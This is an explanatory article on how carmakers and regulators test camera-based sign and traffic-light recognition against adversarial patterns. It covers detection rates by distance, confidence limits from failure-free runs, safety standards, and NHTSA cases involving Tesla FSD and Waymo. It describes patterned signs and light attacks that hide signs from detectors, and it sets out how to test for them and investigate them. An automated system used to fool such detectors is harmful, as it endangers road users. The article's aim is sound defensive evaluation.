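A carmaker that adds a defence against adversarial attacks has to show that its cars still stop in time for real signs. A detection rate averaged over all distances can't show this, but the main safety standards leave the choice of test largely to the carmaker. In the United States, regulators often learn about a problem only after cars have driven past signals on public roads.

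### What a useful test reports

Suppose a team drives a car towards a 0.75 m STOP sign at 35 mph, 300 times with a plain sign and 300 times with a patterned one. The table shows hypothetical results for the example camera's full frame. As before, the car needs 44 m to stop gently and 28 m to stop hard.

| Distance | Sign width in pixels | Plain sign found | Patterned sign found | Can a first detection here stop the car? |
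|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 m | 14–21 | 40% | 10% | Yes, gently |
| 44–60 m | 21–28 | 80% | 30% | Yes, gently |
| 28–44 m | 28–44 | 97% | 60% | Yes, with harder braking |
| Under 28 m | over 44 | 100% | 99% | No |

The detector finds the patterned sign 50% of the time on average across the four bands, but this figure includes the last band, where detection comes too late. The most important results are those between 28 and 44 m, the near end of the system-critical range, because this is the car's last chance to stop. Beyond 60 m, where the detector misses most signs even without the pattern, the plain-sign column matters most.

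The pixel widths make the results useful for other cameras. Through the 30° lens, a sign 60 m away is 45 pixels wide, about as wide as a sign 28 m away in the ordinary frame. A team with that lens could estimate its detection rates from the table, at least in clear weather.

The test also has to record what the car does, since per-frame detection rates predict this poorly. The team should report how often the car crossed the line, where it began to brake and how hard it braked. A car that brakes at 3.4 m/s² for the plain sign and 6 m/s² for the patterned one may stop in every run, but the harder braking leaves it without the margin it would need on a wet road.

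Traffic light tests should count wrong colours, especially a false green, separately from missed lights. The baseline for a false sign should be an ordinary poster in the same place.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a car completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

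p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a car completes three test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 63%. A car that failed in 63% of all approaches would still complete three in a row without a failure about one time in twenty.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

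If a system has no failures in n test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n, provided n is at least about 30. For 300 runs, the limit is 1.0% with no failures and about 1.6% with one. The broadest test of attacks on production cars used three runs for each combination of car, sign and pattern, so it could rule out only very high success rates for any one combination.

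Counting frames instead of runs does not solve the problem. The 30 mph approach described earlier contains 167 frames, so two such approaches provide 334 frames but still only two runs. Two runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 78%.

Comparing two signs takes more test runs than testing one. If a car fails to stop at a plain stop sign in 5% of runs and at a patterned one in 10%, a team needs about 430 runs with each sign for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few teams can do this on a test track for every speed and type of weather. They can do most of the runs in a simulator, but they still need enough real runs to check that the simulator produces similar detection rates at each distance.

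Even a 1% failure rate is far too high for ordinary signs, because a car that passes ten STOP signs a day would run one about every ten days. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 approaches without a failure, which only a large fleet can provide. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. If its cars met one STOP sign every ten miles, they would make 300,000 approaches in about ten days. Comparing the cameras' detections with the map would show which permanent signs they had missed.

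A series of test runs without failures does not limit how often attacks could succeed, because attackers do not choose patterns at random. If 300 runs with one pattern produce no failures, the result applies only to that pattern on that car in those conditions. An attacker who sees the pattern fail can design another. Testers should therefore also report how many patterns they tried, what they knew about the car's software, and whether they redesigned their patterns to get past the defence.

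### What standards require

ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera and a detector can both work as designed and still miss a sign in low sun. Detecting a 9-pixel sign from a car at 65 mph is clearly this kind of problem. Under the standard, developers look for such conditions, set a target for acceptable risk and test whether the system meets it. They choose the numerical target themselves, and the standard does not cover cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, adds guidance for components based on machine learning, including their training data and robustness. Neither document sets a minimum sign size.

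UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024 and requires manufacturers to assess threats and reduce the risks. Its list of examples mentions interference with sensors and also includes forged satellite-navigation messages, which covers the GPS attack on traffic light recognition. A printed pattern is harder to classify because it changes the scene without touching the car's electronics. Manufacturers might treat it as a cyber threat or as an ordinary recognition problem, or might not test for it under either heading.

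The European rules on speed assistance test sign recognition, but there is little reason for them to require it at long range. A car can display the correct limit in time even if it first reads the sign from a few metres away, but reading a STOP sign at that distance would be too late.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires systems limited to 60 km/h to have a forward detection range of at least 46 m for other road users. At that distance, a car 1.8 m wide appears 65 pixels wide on the example camera, while a STOP sign appears 27 pixels wide. Regulators could write a similar rule for signs and lamps, with a separate distance for each speed. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies mainly on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe, supported by audits and tests.

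None of these texts sets a minimum distance or pixel size for recognising a sign or a traffic light.

American regulators can also act against a system that violates no specific standard. Waymo's school bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is an example. The form's fields for a violated federal safety standard are blank, and the recall concerns a safety defect discovered on the road.

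### Red lights and Tesla

A software-driven car may run a red light for two broad reasons. The software may fail to detect the light or get its colour wrong, or it may have the right information but plan the wrong movement. Better detection at range helps only with the first problem.

The largest recent investigation involving traffic signals concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, although some of the incidents involved wrong-way driving or improper lane use rather than red lights.

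Eighteen complaints and one media report alleged that a car did not stay stopped at a red light, did not stop fully, or did not detect and display the light correctly. In six other reports, a car entered a junction on red and crashed. At least some of these cars had apparently come to a complete stop first, so a failure to detect the light at long range is unlikely to have caused those crashes. The software may have misread the light from the stop line. On the example camera, a lamp 12 m beyond the line is 41 pixels wide, and one 55 m beyond it is 9 pixels wide. The software could also have used a green light meant for another lane, or read the red correctly and driven on.

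Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action. This repetition suggests a local cause, such as the layout of the lights or a map error, rather than a general weakness in detecting small lamps.

In December 2025, the agency sent Tesla questions that could separate these explanations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. At 35 mph, that covers about the last 470 m. For each crash, Tesla has to state:

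- how the software perceived and classified the signals and signs
- whether this was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map
- what the car displayed to the driver
- what movement the software planned

The software's record of the light would show whether it mistook red for green or detected red and still planned to cross. The letter contains no direct question about how far away the car first detected the light, but investigators could calculate this distance from the timeline and the car's speed and position.

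The detailed timeline covers only crashes, so it leaves out cases in which a driver braked in time, which are also valuable evidence about perception. The letter does, however, request video and data logs for all the incidents. The number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by the time of the letter. Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the agency extended the deadline for Tesla's answers to 23 February 2026.

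### School buses and Waymo

Waymo's first school bus recall concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then moved off too early. The software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how it predicted the movements of other road users, it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

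A stop arm must be at least 0.45 m across under US rules, which is only about 17 pixels at 44 m on the example camera. But these cars had already reacted to the bus, so detecting the arm from farther away would not have fixed the fault. The recall also shows why a test result applies only to the software version tested. An update to the prediction software made the cars pass buses, even if their sign detection had not changed.

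Cars continued to pass buses after the repair. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The query suggests that the car's software was uncertain about the signals even when the car was stationary in clear daylight, but the immediate cause of the violation was the worker's answer.

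In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but violations lead to citations only if someone records them, and schools close for much of the summer.

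An earlier incident in Atlanta may have been a perception failure. NHTSA describes a Waymo car that stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and past its stop arm near children getting off. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* If so, the car needed to recognise the bus and allow for signals hidden from its cameras, since a sharper camera in the same position would not have helped.

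### Fog, glare and closed lanes

The clearest official evidence of detection failures concerns vehicles rather than signs. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's software did not detect that camera visibility was poor, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's records include further crashes in which the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

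In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the case covers 3.2 million vehicles. The findings also matter for signs, because glare and haze reduce the contrast of a distant sign before they hide a nearby car. However, the findings do not show how often the software misses signs in these conditions.

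Freeway roadworks combine high speed with signs that are not on the map. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they could enter construction zones at speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that cars in the Phoenix area had driven past signs announcing ramp closures and into construction zones six times in April. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves open how often the cars failed to see a construction zone and how often they saw it but failed to act. Detection rates by distance for temporary signs and cones would help to distinguish the two.

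More such incidents followed that recall, and California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States and issued another recall, but was still working on a repair.

Waymo issued a second recall at the same time, for junctions where police direct traffic. This followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The car had detected the officer, so the difficulty was in choosing what to do once the officer was out of sight. Choosing how long a tracker should keep a sign that the detector has missed is a similar problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of recalled vehicles as 4,488.

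*NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports a petition covering about 1,000 vehicles. A car may speed in a school zone because it missed the sign, failed to recognise that the lower limit was active, or identified the limit correctly but exceeded it.

### Recognising an attack after a crash

None of the causes given in these investigations and recalls is an adversarial attack. This is only weak evidence that attacks do not happen on the road, because a successful hiding attack would look much like an ordinary missed sign in the car's logs. Missing data makes attacks even harder to find, and in the low-visibility case, NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

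Investigators would need the original camera frames, the exact software version and the sign itself, before a road crew cleans or replaces it. They could then run the same software on the original frames and on copies edited to show an unmarked sign. If the software detects the unmarked sign at the same distance and in the same light, the marks on the real sign probably caused the miss. If it misses both, the software's ordinary difficulty with distant signs is the better explanation.

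This comparison would not prove that someone intended an attack, since graffiti or dirt can also confuse a detector. As a control, investigators could add random marks of the same size and colours. If the random marks rarely hide the sign but the real ones consistently do, the real ones are more likely to have been deliberately optimised. Investigators could also drive past the actual sign several times, then repeat this with a clean replacement.

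Several incidents at one place would justify an inspection, but they can have causes other than an attack, as in the Joppa case. Attacks with light are harder to trace because they leave nothing on the sign. An infrared pattern may be visible in the car's recordings even though witnesses saw an ordinary sign, and a laser aimed at the camera may leave coloured bands across the image. This evidence is lost if the car saves only a list of detected objects.
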